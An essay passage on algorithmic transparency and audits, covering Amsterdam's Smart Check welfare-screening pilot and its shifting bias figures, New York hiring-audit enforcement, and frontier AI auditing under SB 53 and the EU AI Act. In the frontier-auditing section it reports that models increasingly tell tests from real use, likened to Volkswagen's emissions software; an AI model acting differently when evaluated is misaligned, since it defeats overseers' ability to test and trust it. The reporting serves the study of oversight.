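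By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more staff and a research division for complex investigations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions. That could greatly improve follow-up, but employers would still decide whether the law covers them, and no audit result would count as failing.

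### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did almost everything advocates of transparency recommend. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

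Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model like the one Caruana's team used for pneumonia. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts, listed the model in a public register and gave its code to journalists who asked for it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by three newsrooms, reports that the city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

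The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. In a 2022 test that had no consequences for applicants, it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants that show how much depends on the choice of measure:

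| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the last measure and against foreigners by the other three. No realistic model can equalise all four measures when one group's applications deserve investigation more often than another's. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Nobody could have derived that choice from the model, however readable it was.

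The city then changed how much weight different past cases had in training. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, and the new model seemed more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, which reversed the original pattern. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, because there were so few applications. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. That would explain the extra investigations but not the new bias. In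 November 2023 the official in charge stopped the pilot.

Transparency failed if its purpose was to make the screening fair, but it helped a good deal if the purpose was to let people discover that the system didn't work before it did much damage. People could read the model and its documentation, but only a trial on new applications showed how it would perform. The city had published its goals and tested its caseworkers for bias as well as the model, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, and the city went back to relying on them, so it's unclear whether applicants are better off.

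The journalists audited the system without seeing anyone's file. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind. The arrangement protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

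The public register has been less useful. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. Contrary to the pilot's findings, the page still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do.

### Auditing the companies behind the most capable models

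In 2026, independent auditing of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, still depends largely on the companies' cooperation. Outside evaluators test some models before release, usually at the developer's invitation and mostly through queries. They may find that a model gives dangerous instructions, but they would need the company's internal records to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Query tests are also becoming less dependable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Volkswagen's emissions software did, though no engineer planned for the models to do so.

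California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to give outside evaluators access to their models. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended safe harbours, which protect good-faith researchers from being sued or losing their accounts for testing a model. They also recommended a system for reporting harms after release, which would give auditors evidence that pre-release tests can't provide.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access ranging from queries to source code. But the Commission needs a reason to investigate, and the Act doesn't require an independent audit of every model.

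The phrase "passed an independent audit" can describe audits of very different rigor. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ranging from a time-limited review of a system to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. A customer who knew the level would have some idea of how much to trust the audit.

### Seeing a fault and being able to act on it

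Ananny and Crawford argue that people can see a system without understanding it or being able to hold anyone to account for it. Exposing a fault may change nothing if the people who see it have no power over those responsible.

Amsterdam presented its plans to the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, and dropped some variables after hearing its views. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, but the city went ahead. The council's members had plenty of information but could not veto it. New York's law similarly leaves candidates to protect themselves by avoiding employers with bad results. A person who needs work may not have that choice, and no law would let her find out how biased the human recruiters are.

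This is a strong objection to the idea that transparency is enough, but it doesn't show that transparency is unnecessary. The official who stopped Smart Check could base that decision on the pilot's results, and the state's auditors could criticise New York's enforcement because they could inspect the department's work. Ananny and Crawford themselves want people to examine the whole arrangement of staff, institutions and technology around an algorithm, which takes more information than examining the algorithm alone.

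Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, answer the objection by requiring that meaningful transparency be technically possible, connect with people's lives and support their ability to change something. By this standard, a bank that shows an applicant her recorded debt should also let her appeal to someone who can reverse the refusal. But the standard is too strict as a test of what people are owed. Carmen Arroyo learned too late why her son had been refused a flat, but she arguably still had a claim to know.

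### How to judge a transparency measure

Suppose the bank plans to replace its one-line refusals with a letter that shows each applicant her recorded figures. It can judge the plan by asking five questions, which apply equally to a model card, a public register or an audit law:

1. What is the purpose? The bank wants to correct mistakes in its records.
2. Who is the audience? The letter is for refused applicants, most of whom have no training in statistics.
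3. What information does this audience need for this purpose, and can it get and understand it? Applicants need the recorded income, debt and years in the job, the source of each figure and a way to appeal. They can spot a wrong debt without knowing the parameters.
4. What evidence would show that the letter has served its purpose? The bank could send the old letter to 1,000 refused applicants, chosen at random, and the new one to another 1,000, then have staff check all the files. Suppose each batch contains 40 mistakes, and applicants corrected 4 of them after the old letter and 30 after the new one. The new letter works.
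5. Would something cheaper or safer do as well? If staff checked every refusal against the original documents, they might catch all 40 mistakes, including those of applicants who never open the letter. If that costs less than handling appeals, correcting mistakes is no longer a sufficient reason for the letter. The bank may still owe applicants an explanation or want to help them qualify next time, but it would have to ask the same questions again for each of those purposes.
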